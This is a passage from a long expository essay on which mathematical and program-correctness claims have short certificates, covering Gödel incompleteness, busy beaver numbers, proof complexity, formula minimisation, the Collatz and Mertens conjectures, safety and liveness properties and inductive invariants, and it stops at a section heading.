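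Chapman and Williams proved the black-box hypothesis for some much weaker algorithms, using a construction similar to T. Suppose a circuit C₁ has a property and C₂ lacks it. For any string y, we can write a circuit that computes whether y contains an odd number of ones, then behaves like C₁ if so and like C₂ if not. An algorithm that can decide the property from the circuit's text can also decide whether y has an odd number of ones. Polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers of "and", "or" and "not" gates cannot do this, so they cannot decide any non-trivial semantic property of general circuits. They cannot even determine what a given circuit outputs when all its input bits are 0.

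## Can a claim that one instance would refute be true and unprovable?

A *Pi-one statement* is a claim that every natural number passes a test that a computer can carry out, so one failing number refutes it. "This program never outputs 0" is an example, because each number can encode an input and a step count, and the test checks that the program does not output 0 on that input within that many steps. Kurt Gödel's 1931 work shows that some true Pi-one statements have no proof in standard arithmetic. The same holds for any other consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check.

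### Two claims about whole numbers

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 28 is 5 + 23. A computer can test any even number by trying all pairs of smaller primes, and if no pair adds up to the number, the conjecture is false. Nobody has found such a number or proved the conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, does not look like a Pi-one statement. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no value. The hypothesis says that every non-real s at which the function is zero has real part ½. But Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, showed that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.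 The inequality is

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ) for every n ≥ 1.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right side is about 28.32. A computer can calculate the right side only to some number of digits, k. So that each test ends, we let one number encode both n and k. The test fails if k digits are enough to show that σ(n) is too large. The test does not have to be fast. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) gives a simple formula for σ(n) that requires the prime factors of n.

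Lagarias's proof relies on two results by Guy Robin. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then σ(n) is at most e^γ n ln ln n for every n ≥ 5041, where γ is about 0.577. The right side of Lagarias's inequality is larger than this bound, so the inequality holds for these n, and a computer check confirmed it for n up to 5040. If the hypothesis is false, then for infinitely many n, σ(n) exceeds e^γ n ln ln n by at least C n ln ln n / (ln n)^β, for some C > 0 and β < ½. The right side of Lagarias's inequality exceeds e^γ n ln ln n by at most 7n / ln n. When n is large enough, this is less than the amount by which σ(n) exceeds it, so the inequality fails for some n.

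### From trillions of checks to a proof

*Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim runs to more than 17 million lines* (2026) reports that mathematicians had checked more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function without finding an exception. A claim can hold in that many cases and still be false. The function li(x) is a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* points out that the estimate is never below the true count for x up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it falls below the true count near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Lagarias had also warned that any counterexample to his inequality would be very large, so the small cases were weak evidence.

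On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct and proves the intended statement. The statement fits on one line, but the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). One checker accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. We now know that Lagarias's inequality holds for every n, including numbers too large for any computer to test.

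Readers who accept this proof have to trust the logic behind Lean, but for a Pi-one statement they only have to trust that the logic is consistent. Suppose a theory proves a false Pi-one statement. Then some number n fails the test, and the theory can prove this by writing out the computation step by step. Since the theory also proves that every number passes, it is inconsistent. A consistent theory that can prove the results of such computations therefore proves only true Pi-one statements.

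The Lean and Mathlib communities also report formal proofs that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof never accept anything false, but these proofs rely on set theory. The consistency of set theory is itself a Pi-one claim, because we can number all strings of symbols and check whether each one is a proof of 0 = 1. Mathematicians have found no such proof in a century, but this again shows only that set theory has passed the tests so far.

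### Gödel's argument

Let T be a consistent theory that can prove the result of any finite computation and whose proofs a computer can check. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true Pi-one statement has no proof in T.

This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. "Program p runs forever on input x" is a Pi-one statement, because we can test, for each t, whether p is still running after t steps. T is consistent, so it proves no false statement of this form. If it also proved every true one, a search through all proofs in T would confirm exactly the cases in which a program runs forever, which no search can do.

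bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a more explicit argument. A machine M searches through all proofs in T and stops if it finds a proof that M never stops. (The recursion theorem, a standard result, allows a program to refer to its own text in this way.) If M stopped, T would have proved a false Pi-one statement, which a consistent theory cannot do. So M never stops. But T cannot prove this, because M would find the proof and stop.

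Assuming that T is consistent, we have just proved that M never stops, which T cannot prove. If T includes enough arithmetic, it can reproduce the argument and prove "if T is consistent, then M never stops". If T could also prove its own consistency, it would prove that M never stops, which is impossible. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

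If we add "T is consistent" to T as an axiom, the new theory proves that M never stops, but it cannot settle whether some other machine stops. Every true Pi-one statement is provable in some theory, since we could make the statement itself an axiom. The proof would then be one line long, but it would convince only people who already accepted the axiom.

### Why an undecidable Pi-one statement is true

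*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Suppose PA can neither prove nor refute some Pi-one statement. If the statement were false, some number would fail its test, and working through the test for that number would give a refutation in PA. PA cannot refute the statement, so it is true.

A proof that PA cannot refute Goldbach's conjecture would therefore be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The argument works only for claims that a single counterexample would refute. It does not work for the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, which no finite calculation can refute.

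A theory can also refute a true Pi-one statement and still be consistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. The new theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but no number does. A proof that a flaw exists is therefore weaker evidence than the flaw itself. We can trust a proof that no number fails as long as the theory is consistent, but consistency is not enough for us to trust a proof that some number fails.

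### Machines that set theory cannot settle

A *Turing machine* has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a finite number of states. For each state and each symbol the current cell can hold, a table specifies either that the machine stops or what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. As Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), every Pi-one statement is equivalent to the claim that some Turing machine, started on a tape of zeros, never stops. The machines for some well-known statements are small.

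| States | The machine stops only if … | Does it run forever? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | in the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, … the odd numbers so far at some point exceed twice the even ones | open |
| 15 | some power of 2 above 256 has no digit 2 in base 3 | open |
| 25 | Goldbach's conjecture is false | open |
| 215 | the ZF axioms of set theory are inconsistent | ZF cannot prove it, if ZF is consistent |
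| 744 | the Riemann hypothesis is false | yes |

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (*ZF*) is strong enough for almost all of mathematics. The 215-state machine lists all proofs in ZF and stops if one of them ends in 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. The machine's table has 430 entries, which fit into about 540 bytes.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine of this sort, which had 7,910 states and was based on a combinatorial statement by Harvey Friedman. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman has not published a proof that the statement is independent of set theory. Later machines search for a contradiction directly. The record had fallen to 432 states by August 2025, and in October 2026 it fell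 from 335 to 215 in ten days. ChatGPT helped find some of these machines. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the one with 215 states, and its verification in the proof assistant Rocq was written with Claude. Adding the axiom of choice to ZF does not change which machines it can prove run forever.

In November 2026 somebody used ChatGPT to find a 192-state machine that stops only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent (theHigherGeometer 2026, on Mastodon). This machine does not lower the record for ZF, because ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

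### The fifth busy beaver number

The busy beaver number S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine started on a tape of zeros takes before stopping, ignoring machines that never stop. If we knew S(25), we could in principle settle Goldbach's conjecture by running its 25-state machine for S(25) steps. If the machine had not stopped by then, it never would. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

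The claim that S(5) = 47,176,870 has two parts. The first is that some five-state machine stops after exactly that many steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, and anyone can check the count by running it. The second is the Pi-one statement that no five-state machine stops after more steps. Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that no one would ever prove this. An online collaboration completed the proof in 2024 and checked it with the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq.

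There are 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables with five states. The proof fills in a table entry only when a run reaches it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. For a machine that stops, the certificate is the number of steps. Every other machine needs a certificate that it runs forever, and the collaboration wrote programs called *deciders* to find these certificates. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) explains that each decider recognises a particular kind of endless behaviour and answers "unknown" when it does not find it.

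The simplest certificate is a loop. If the machine returns to an earlier arrangement of state and tape, possibly shifted along the tape, it must repeat the same steps forever. A checker can confirm this by running the machine until the arrangement repeats.

Most of the other deciders look for a *closed tape language*, which is Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues' term for a set of arrangements that includes the starting one, contains the successor of each of its members and contains no arrangement in which the machine stops. For example, suppose a machine in state A reads 0, writes 1, moves right and stays in state A, but stops if it reads 1. The arrangements in which the machine is in state A, with a block of 1s immediately to its left and 0s everywhere else, form a closed tape language. The starting arrangement is one of these, with an empty block. Each step lengthens the block by one and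 leaves a 0 under the machine, so it never reads a 1.

The set usually includes many arrangements that the machine never reaches, but this does no harm as long as none of them makes it stop. A larger set can be much simpler to describe. One method records only which short blocks of symbols can occur on the tape. It settled more than 99.87% of the machines that the search for loops had left unsettled.

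Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One, Skelet #1, behaves apparently chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof for all but two of the machines into Lean, and that the collaboration added the last two by 25 July.

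Finding S(6) requires settling whether Antihydra, the six-state machine in the table above, ever stops. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, and it stops if the odd results ever number more than twice the even ones. That would become ever less likely if odd and even results were about equally common, but nobody can prove that it never happens. Confirming that a machine does stop can also take a proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that the current record holder runs for more steps than a tower of exponents 10^10^10^… whose height is itself such a tower, which is too many to simulate.

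For large enough n, ZF cannot prove the value of S(n). If it could prove the value of S(215), it could also prove its own consistency, because running the 215-state machine for that many steps would show whether the machine ever halts. The smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson had conjectured that ZF fails at n = 20, and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he considered lowering this to 7, 8 or 9.

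### How much longer proofs can get

For a formula with n variables, a truth table limits how long the shortest proof can be. Pi-one statements have no comparable limit, even if we consider only those that T can prove. If we could compute a limit from the length of the statement, we could check every string up to that limit to find out whether T proves the statement. But no procedure can decide which Pi-one statements a consistent theory proves. Given such a procedure, we could write a program D that uses it to find out whether the theory proves "D never outputs 0". If so, D outputs 0, and the theory has proved a false Pi-one statement. If not, D outputs 1 and stops. The record of this run can then be turned into a proof, within the theory, that D never outputs 0, so the procedure was wrong.

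Gödel announced in 1936 that a stronger theory can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a simple argument for this *speed-up theorem*. Let C be the statement that T is consistent, and let T⁺ be T with C as an extra axiom. For any statement A, T⁺ has a very short proof of "C or A", because C is an axiom. T proves "C or A" exactly when T with the axiom "not C" proves A. If a computable function of the length of the T⁺ proof bounded the length of T's shortest proof, we could decide whether T with "not C" proves A. But T with "not C" is consistent, so no procedure can decide which statements it proves.

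#### Proofs that there is no short contradiction

A more concrete example is Con(n), the statement that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1. T⁺ can prove it in a few lines by putting n into its extra axiom. T can prove it by listing every string of at most n symbols, but this takes exponentially many steps.

Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that theories such as PA and ZF have much shorter proofs of their own Con(n), of length polynomial in n. Such a theory T cannot define truth for all its formulas, but it can define truth for formulas with at most n symbols. It can then prove that its axioms of this size are true, that its rules of inference derive only true formulas from true ones, and that 0 = 1 is not true. Every formula in a proof with at most n symbols also has at most n symbols, so no such proof can end in 0 = 1. The definition of truth gets longer as n grows, so these proofs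 do not combine into a single proof that T is consistent.

Friedman and Pudlák also showed that T's proofs of Con(n) must have length at least n^ε for some ε > 0. The argument uses a self-referential statement that is true exactly when it has no proof in T with at most m symbols. If T is consistent, the statement is true, so every proof of it in T has more than m symbols. T can derive the statement from Con(n) in a few steps when n is a suitable polynomial in m, so T's proof of Con(n) cannot be much shorter than m. Writing n takes only about log n digits, so T's proofs are exponentially longer than those of T⁺.

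#### The link to NP and coNP

Con(n) covers finitely many strings, and a checker can test each one quickly, so Cook's translation turns Con(n) into a tautology of size polynomial in n. *On NP ∩ coNP proof complexity generators* (Krajíček, 2025) describes a general correspondence of this kind between theories and proof systems. The correspondence goes back to work by Cook in 1975 and by Krajíček and Pudlák in 1989.

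If NP = coNP, some proof system has short proofs of all tautologies. Let S be PA with the extra axiom that this system proves only tautologies. For any consistent theory T, the system has a short proof of the tautology that encodes Con(n), the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. S would then prove Con(n) in length polynomial in n by verifying that short proof and applying the extra axiom, even if T is much stronger than S.

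Pudlák conjectured that no consistent theory S can do this for every consistent T. A proof of this conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that the conjecture holds if and only if tautologies have no optimal proof system. Relative to Egidy's oracle, NP ≠ coNP and an optimal proof system exists, so no relativizing proof can derive Pudlák's conjecture from NP ≠ coNP.

Krajíček gives another conditional route to NP ≠ coNP. Suppose a proof system proves "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₘ", where no two of these formulas share a variable. At least one of them must be a tautology, since otherwise we could combine assignments that falsify each one into an assignment that falsifies the whole formula. But even given the proof, it may be hard to find out which one is a tautology. Krajíček's hypothesis is that, for some strong proof system, no efficient algorithm can always find a tautology among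 them in a constant number of guesses, even if it receives a falsifying assignment after each wrong guess. The hypothesis is true if some one-to-one function is easy to compute but hard enough to reverse. Krajíček proves that the hypothesis implies NP ≠ coNP if certain models of a weak arithmetic can be extended in a particular way, but whether they can is still an open problem.

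## Which flaws have no short witness either?

A failing input is a useful witness because a checker can test it quickly. For some claims, though, testing a proposed counterexample means answering another question about every possible case, so the counterexample alone proves nothing. This happens when the claim contains a *quantifier alternation*, a switch between "for all" and "there exists". For example, "For every input there is a time by which the program stops" contains a switch, while "Every input passes this quick test" does not.

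### A formula that could be shorter

The formula (x and y) or (x and z) contains four variable occurrences. The formula x and (y or z) is true under the same assignments and contains three, so the claim that the first formula is as short as possible is false. The shorter formula is the natural witness, but a checker also has to confirm that the two are equivalent. Trying assignments one by one takes eight trials here and up to 2¹⁰⁰ for formulas with 100 variables. Two formulas A and B are equivalent exactly when "(A and B) or (not A and not B)" is a tautology, so the check is itself a coNP question.

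Wrong candidates are usually easy to reject. *General Boolean Formula Minimization with QBF Solvers*, a 2023 comparison of minimisation algorithms, estimates that comparing a formula with a random shorter one takes fewer than two assignments on average, because half of the comparisons end after one. But a correct candidate matches the formula on every assignment, so a checker that relies on testing assignments has to try them all.

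The general question is whether a formula F has an equivalent with at most k mentions of variables. It has the form

there is a formula G with at most k mentions such that, for every assignment, F and G have the same value.

This puts it in Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose questions have the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a given condition holds?" *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* (2011) notes that a variant of this problem was a major motivation for defining the hierarchy in 1972.

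The case k = 0 shows why a short certificate is unlikely. A formula without variables is either "true" or "false", so the question is whether F has the same value under every assignment. If every "yes" had a short certificate, every tautology would have one too, because the certificate would show that F is constant and evaluating F on any one assignment would show that its value is "true". NP would then equal coNP.

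Christopher Umans proved in 2001 that the question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ when the formulas are lists of "and" terms joined by "or". He and David Buchfuhrer extended this to all formulas in 2008, but their reduction queried an oracle. Jaakkola removed the need for the oracle in *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* (2026), with a proof that GPT-Sol-6.1 discovered.

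The reduction starts from n rules θ₁, …, θₙ that together cover every case, and asks whether some k of them are enough. It adds variables p₁, …, pₙ, q and r and builds the formula

D or (r and (not q or not p₁ or … or not pₙ)),

where D is true if at least one pᵢ is false and some rule has both pᵢ and θᵢ true. Suppose that k of the rules cover every case. Then the list of n negated variables can be cut to the k that belong to those rules. The cut could matter only when some pᵢ is false and D is false. In that situation, one of the k rules applies to the case, and its own pᵢ must be false, since otherwise D would be true. The shortened list is therefore true as well. Conversely, Jaakkola shows that any short enough equivalent formula contains such a list, and that its rules cover every case. To control the length, the reduction replaces some variables with long "and" combinations of new ones,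 which makes each mention expensive.

The problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP. If either "this formula can be shortened to k mentions" or "it cannot" always had a short certificate when true, NP would equal coNP. So unless NP = coNP, neither the claim nor its flaw has short certificates in general.

When formulas are easy to compare, a formula that is longer than necessary does have a short witness. In *Horn formulas*, each clause has at most one variable without a "not" in front of it, and an efficient procedure can test whether two such formulas are equivalent. A shorter equivalent formula is therefore a short certificate that the original is not minimal, and the minimisation problem is NP-complete.

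### Programs that must stop on every input

The same thing happens when we drop all limits on time and length. "Program p stops on every input" means that for every n there is a t such that p stops on n within t steps. This is a *Pi-two statement*, with one more quantifier than a Pi-one statement. A flaw here is an input on which p runs forever. The input may be a single digit, but running p on it for a billion steps shows only that p has not stopped yet. "p runs forever on this input" is itself a Pi-one statement, and for any given consistent theory, some true statements of this kind have no proof in it.

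A program that runs forever on some input is flawed, but no search can confirm every flaw of this kind. For any program p and input x, we can write a program that ignores its own input and runs p on x. This new program has the flaw exactly when p runs forever on x, and no search can confirm every case where that happens. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, no search can confirm every correct program either, because no finite list of a program's outputs shows that it stops on every other input.

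### The Collatz conjecture

One step of the Collatz process halves a positive whole number n if it is even and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. Starting from 17, repeated steps give 26, 13, 20, 10, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1, after which 2 and 1 alternate. Lothar Collatz conjectured in the 1930s that every starting number reaches 1. *Bonded Trajectories of the 3x+γ Problem* (2023) writes this as the Pi-two statement that for every n there is a k such that k steps lead from n to 1.

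The conjecture can fail in two ways. A sequence that returns to an earlier number is in a cycle. Vasilyev (2026) observes in *Up or down by half* that a sequence that never repeats a number must tend to infinity, because it can visit each number below any limit only once.

A second cycle would be a finite witness. Negative numbers have one, in which −5 leads to −7, then −10, then back to −5. For positive numbers, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem* (Barina, 2026) reports that a distributed computation has confirmed the conjecture up to about 2⁷¹. *Strongly and Weakly Admissible Integer Triplets for a Class of Modular Discrete* (2026) calculates from this limit that a second cycle would contain at least 217,976,794,617 numbers. Each needs at least 72 bits, so the full list would take about two terabytes. But one number from the cycle is enough, because a checker can apply the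 rule until that number returns. For a cycle of the minimum length, this would take under four minutes at a billion steps a second.

A sequence that grows forever would leave no such record. If 2ᵏ is the highest power of 2 that divides m + 1, then m rises for k steps in a row and reaches

(3/2)ᵏ(m + 1) − 1,

a formula that Verger-Gaugry (2026), in *Divergent Trajectories in the 3x+1 Problem and a S-Units Equation*, proves. The number 7 is 2³ − 1, so it rises three times, to 11, 17 and 26, and then falls to 1 as above. The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 rises a thousand times in a row, to 3¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1. We can choose a starting number that rises for as long as we like, so a long climb is no evidence of an endless one. Somebody might still prove that a particular sequence never comes down, but nothing guarantees that such a proof exists.

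A proof that Peano arithmetic cannot refute Goldbach's conjecture would show that the conjecture is true, but the same result for the Collatz conjecture would only rule out a second cycle.

*The 3x+1 Problem* (2021), an overview by Lagarias, states that nobody knows whether the Collatz problem is undecidable. The problem is known to be undecidable for generalised Collatz rules, which sort numbers by their remainder on division by a fixed number and apply a different linear formula to each group. Lagarias's annotated bibliography describes how Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon translated any program into such a rule, so that every starting number reaches 1 exactly when the program stops on every input. The general problem is therefore as hard as any Pi-two question. Kurtz cautioned in a Usenet post that this gives very little information about the original problem, because a family of problems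 that hard also contains easy ones.

### Safety and liveness

Engineers meet the same division in systems meant to run indefinitely, such as a lift controller. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

- In a *safety property*, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. An example is "the doors never open between floors".
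- In a *liveness property*, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. An example is "the lift eventually answers every call".

A recording of a lift's doors opening between floors is a finite witness, but a recording of an unanswered call is not, because the lift may still come. Adding a deadline makes a finite witness possible. "The lift answers every call within five minutes" is a safety property, and a recording of just over five minutes can refute it. Engineers still need liveness properties, though. Lamport (2024) points out in *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm meant to keep two processes from being in a critical section at the same time does so trivially if no process ever enters. A lift that never moves or opens its doors is safe in the same sense.

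Many specifications combine safety and liveness. A program is fully correct if it never stops with a wrong answer, which is a safety property, and always stops, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P combines a safety property and a liveness property in this way. Let S be the set of runs that never reach a point where P has become impossible, and let L contain all runs that satisfy P and all runs outside S. S is a safety property because any run outside it reaches an identifiable point after which no continuation can be in S. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation is outside S and so in L. The runs in both S and L are exactly those that satisfy P.

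If the system has finitely many states, a liveness flaw can still have a finite witness. The witness is a run that returns to an earlier state without having answered the call, forming a loop that the system could repeat forever. The same kind of loop certified endless runs in the busy beaver project. The loop can be very long, since a controller with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

### Secrets that take two runs to expose

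Suppose a bank's website must not reveal which customers are in debt. Two customers, one in debt and one not, enter the same details and see different pages. Neither visit breaks the rule by itself, so the witness is the pair of visits. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* in *Hyperproperties* (2009) for a condition on the whole set of a system's possible runs. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) includes robustness, the requirement that a small change in the input not change the output much. A violation of robustness also consists of two runs.

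When two finite runs are enough to show a violation, we can reduce the problem to ordinary safety by treating two copies of the system, run side by side, as a single system. Other violations take more runs. If a system splits a secret into k shares and can output one share per run, showing that it can leak the whole secret takes k runs. Clarkson and Schneider extend the side-by-side method to any fixed k.

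Some secrecy conditions have no finite witness of this kind. Consider a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the condition that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A second system that always outputs the secret bit violates the condition. But every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so no collection of runs can prove the violation. The condition requires that for every run there is another run with a different secret and the same output. To refute it, we have to show that one of these matching runs is missing, which requires knowing all the runs.

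### Strategies and error rates

Games can have many quantifier switches. Suppose two players take turns setting the 100 variables of a formula, and the first player wins if the formula ends up true. "The first player can force a win" means that there is a first move such that for every reply there is a second move, and so on, switching between "there is" and "for every" 99 times. One lost game, recorded in 100 bits, refutes the claim that a particular strategy always wins. Refuting the claim that a winning strategy exists is much harder, because the second player's counter-strategy needs a reply to every sequence of moves, and a full table of replies would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. A short program might produce the same replies, but confirming that it beats every line of play is again a coNP question. Parity games and mean-payoff games avoid this difficulty, since a list with one move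 for each position certifies the winner.

Claims about error rates also lack a single witness, but for a different reason. "This program fails on at most 1% of its inputs" allows failures, so one failing input doesn't refute it. For a program with 64 input bits, refuting the claim completely would take a list of more than 1.8 × 10¹⁷ failing inputs. In practice, people test a random sample instead. If 30 of 1,000 random inputs fail, the claim is very probably false, since a program that meets it would fail at least 30 of the 1,000 inputs less than once in four million samples. If none fail, the claim is very probably true, since a program with a failure rate above 1% would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 23,000 samples. For such claims, correctness is about as easy to support as a flaw, as long as the true rate is not close to the limit. But a list of 30 failures convinces only someone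 who knows that the inputs were random, because a seller or a critic could have picked them.

A violated requirement on an average over all runs can also lack a short witness. Clarkson and Schneider consider the requirement that a system's mean response time stay below one second. No finite set of slow runs refutes it, because enough other fast runs could bring the mean down.

### A counterexample too large to write down

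Even a claim with no quantifier alternation can have a flaw with no short witness, because the number that refutes a Pi-one statement can be enormous.

In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that a running total, M(x), always stays between −√x and √x for x above 1. Each whole number up to x adds 1 to the total if it is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 if the number of primes is odd, and counts as 0 if a square above 1 divides it. The number 1 has no prime factors, so it adds 1. For x = 10, the total is −1. The conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis.

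Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without finding an x that violates it. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, explain the method. If the conjecture were true, M(x)/√x would be very close to a sum of waves,

2 Σ α cos(γ ln x − ψ),

with one wave for each zero of the zeta function above the real axis. Each zero determines its wave's size α, frequency γ and shift ψ. The sizes add up to infinity, so the sum exceeds 1 wherever enough of the large waves peak together. Odlyzko and te Riele found such a place with *lattice reduction*, a method for finding short combinations of long vectors. In 1987 János Pintz proved that if a smoothed version of the sum is large enough at ln x = y, the conjecture fails somewhere below exp(y + √y). Later searches found smaller values of y.

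| Year of the search | The smallest counterexample is below |
|---|---|
| 1985 | exp(3.21 × 10⁶⁴) |
| 2006 | exp(1.59 × 10⁴⁰) |
| 2014 | exp(1.004 × 10³³) |
| 2023 | exp(1.017 × 10²⁹) |
| 2025 | exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹) |

Kim and Nguyen's search for the last of these took barely half a day on a single processor core. A number of that size has about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits and would fill 3.5 million terabytes, roughly 18,000 times as much as the Pythagorean triple proof. The smallest counterexample may be far smaller. Its best known lower bound is 10¹⁶, because in 2018 Greg Hurst computed M(x) for every x up to that point.

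The upper bound also makes the disproof more trustworthy. A consistent theory can prove that some number fails a test when none does, but not if it also proves an explicit upper bound on that number. If every number up to the bound passed, the theory could prove this case by case, contradicting its proof that one of them fails.

*A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) called the search for the exact first counterexample to Mertens's conjecture futile for now, partly because ruling out counterexamples up to exp(10¹⁹) would also rule out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis over a vast range. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 has since ruled out all such exceptions, but it does not locate the first counterexample.

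## How does an inductive invariant certify a program, and why is it hard to find?

A finite run that ends in a bad state proves that a program violates a safety property. The usual certificate that a program satisfies the property is an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that no bad state satisfies. The closed tape languages of the busy beaver project are inductive invariants for Turing machines. Engineers also use inductive invariants to certify software and chips.

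### The three conditions

A *state* of a program records the value of every variable and the place the program has reached in its code. A *step* leads from one state to the next. A condition I on states is an inductive invariant if it meets three conditions:

- **Start:** every starting state satisfies I.
- **Step:** if a state satisfies I, so does every state that the program can reach from it in one step.
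- **Safety:** no bad state satisfies I.

The program begins in a state that satisfies I and no step can change that, so no run reaches a bad state.

Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives the example of a small loop that starts with x = 1 and y = 1. Each step adds the current x to y and then adds 1 to x, so the first states (x, y) are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7) and (5, 11). We want to prove that y is always at least 1.

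This is true, but "y ≥ 1" is not an inductive invariant. The state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies it, and the next state, x = 0, y = 0, violates it. The loop never reaches x = −1, but "y ≥ 1" does not rule that state out. A state like this is called a *counterexample to induction*. It shows a gap in the proof, which may or may not come from a flaw in the program.

Adding the condition x ≥ 0 closes the gap. We can check "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" by hand:

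- **Start:** x and y are both 1, so both parts hold.
- **Step:** if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, then x + 1 ≥ 0 and y + x ≥ 1.
- **Safety:** a bad state has y below 1, which the invariant excludes.

In this loop we can prove x ≥ 0 by itself and then use it to prove y ≥ 1. Bradley's other loop replaces both x and y with x + y at each step, and there neither inequality is inductive by itself. For example, x = 0 and y = −1 satisfy x ≥ 0, but the next step gives x = −1. The two inequalities are inductive only together, so somebody has to think of the combination.

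The proof also assumes ordinary whole numbers. With 32-bit integers, the first loop reaches x = 65,536 and y = 2,147,450,881, and the next addition makes y negative. The step condition fails at a state the program reaches, so this counterexample to induction exposes a flaw.

### Why a few lines cover infinitely many runs

The step condition concerns a single step from any state that satisfies I, regardless of how many steps came before. An invariant, like a closed tape language, can also include states that never occur. The first loop's states are described exactly by y = 1 + x(x − 1)/2 with x ≥ 1, which gives y = 22 when x = 7. The invariant is simpler because it also allows states such as x = 7 and y = 1.

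Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed this way of reasoning about programs in the late 1960s. In Hoare's rule for the loop "while B do S", P describes the states before the loop and Q describes what should hold after it. The rule requires an invariant I such that P implies I, S preserves I whenever B is true, and I together with "not B" implies Q.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, apply the rule to a loop that starts with a = 0 and j = 1. While j ≤ m, it either adds 1 to a or subtracts 1, unpredictably, and then adds 1 to j. The claim is that a ends up between −m and m. For m = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs, and m can be any positive whole number. One line covers them all:

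−(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1 and 1 ≤ j ≤ m + 1.

At the start, both bounds on a are 0. Each pass changes a by 1 and widens the bounds by 1 in both directions. When the loop ends, j is greater than m but at most m + 1, so j = m + 1 and a lies between −m and m.

Every safe program has an inductive invariant, because the set of states it can reach is one. A suitable set can be hard to describe briefly, and how hard depends on the language used. *CIll* (Su, Bu et al., 2026) gives a circuit whose proof needs the invariant r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄, where each r is a W-bit number. This invariant takes one line in arithmetic, but its length grows exponentially with W when it is written as clauses about individual bits, without abbreviations.

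### What it costs to check an invariant

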